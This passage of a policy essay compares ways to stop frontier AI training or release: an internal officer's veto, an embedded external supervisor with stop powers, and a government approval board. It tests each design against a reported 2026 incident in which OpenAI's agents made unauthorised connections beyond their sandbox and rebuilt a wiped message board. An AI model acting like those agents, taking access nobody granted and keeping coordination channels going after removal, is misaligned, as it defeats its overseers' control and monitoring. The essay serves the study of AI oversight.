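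Directors may also be unable to follow the technical argument. Appointing AI researchers to the board would not necessarily fix this, as Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk. Under the illustrative rule, though, directors can ask which claims the two sides dispute, hire an expert and judge whether the chief executive has answered the officer's objection, without having to settle the science. If three of the seven directors remain unconvinced or confused, the refusal stands.

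### A stop held outside the company

Rosenbacke and colleagues would give an outsider the power to stop a training run. They write that independent evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop", and that an evaluator who can only publish is an auditor whose report may arrive after the run.

Developers have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. METR will publish the results of its assessments at Anthropic (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce will stay for six weeks (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

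These evaluators have limited freedom even to investigate and publish. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that evaluators at OpenAI have no access to its internal chat and can speak only to certain staff, and that none of them will check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported from unnamed sources that both companies had sought strict control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its evaluation and runs a joint business group with the firm, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic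 have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

The supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would also work inside the developer, but would be paid from a pool funded by all participating developers. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the company's board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. If the concern remained unresolved, one person on the supervisor's team, who did not report to the chief executive, could stop the developer from starting a training run above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox. The developer could appeal quickly, and only the independent body could extend an emergency stop.

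The proposed contract would require stops only after a set number of developers had signed, which reduces the fear of acting alone. But Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract is weakest when it matters most, because a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad.

This design deals better with the agreeable officer than an internal veto does, because the company neither chooses nor pays the person who refuses. But the supervisor would still rely on the company for information, and its own staff might hope to work there. The supervisor might also be reluctant to act. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

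Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a public board with more power than either the internal officer or the embedded supervisor. The board is designed for a single government project, though Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project should exist. Congress would give the board binding legal authority, and technical experts would be full members. A supermajority would have to approve a model at each of four checkpoints: before pretraining, after pretraining, before internal use, and before the model received new permissions. At each checkpoint, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system was safe in a particular setting.

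One model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may come from one party. The AGI board would have more power, because the Department of Energy can reject the nuclear board's recommendations.

A similar board over private developers would apply one standard to all of them, and no company could dismiss its members. Five companies that each developed three models a year would bring it 60 safety cases, more than one a week. The larger worry is that the board would concentrate power. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine it to technical safety and leave strategy to others, but concedes that the two overlap. A president could still fill the board with allies, and after the unexplained suspension of Claude Fable 5, developers would have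 reason to worry about how a politically chosen board might treat a company out of favour.

### The Hugging Face attack under each design

The attack of July 2026 is a hard test for a mandate, because OpenAI's agents were being evaluated and nobody had proposed to release them. As Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, testing the final version of a model could not have caught the attack. A veto over release alone would have made no difference, however it was designed.

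The illustrative clauses might have helped in May, when engineers first saw unauthorised traffic, if the company had listed such connections among the events that stop work automatically. They might also have helped later. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN scientific panel, report that OpenAI rebuilt a service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, and that the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. The officer deciding whether to sign for that restart would have had a reason to ask what the first board was for, but might still have accepted a harmless explanation, as the engineers did.

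Evaluators with full access to the logs might have recognised the pattern before the July audit. They could have warned OpenAI or published their concerns, but OpenAI would still have decided whether to stop. The embedded supervisor could have ordered a stop, since agents outside a sandbox are on its list. But the list would not have helped until someone noticed, because OpenAI had never given the agents permission to leave the sandbox and so had no decision to submit.

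The government board would have faced the same difficulty, because the agents took access that nobody had requested at a checkpoint. The staff-triggered pause in that proposal could have worked in May, but only if an engineer had been alarmed enough by the traffic to call the duty contact. An automatic stop does not depend on that judgement, so it is the most useful single rule for this case, whoever holds the veto.

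The designs also differ in what officials could establish after an incident. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under the illustrative clauses, an inspector could start by asking who signed for the restart, and a missing signature would be a breach whether or not the agents then harmed anyone.
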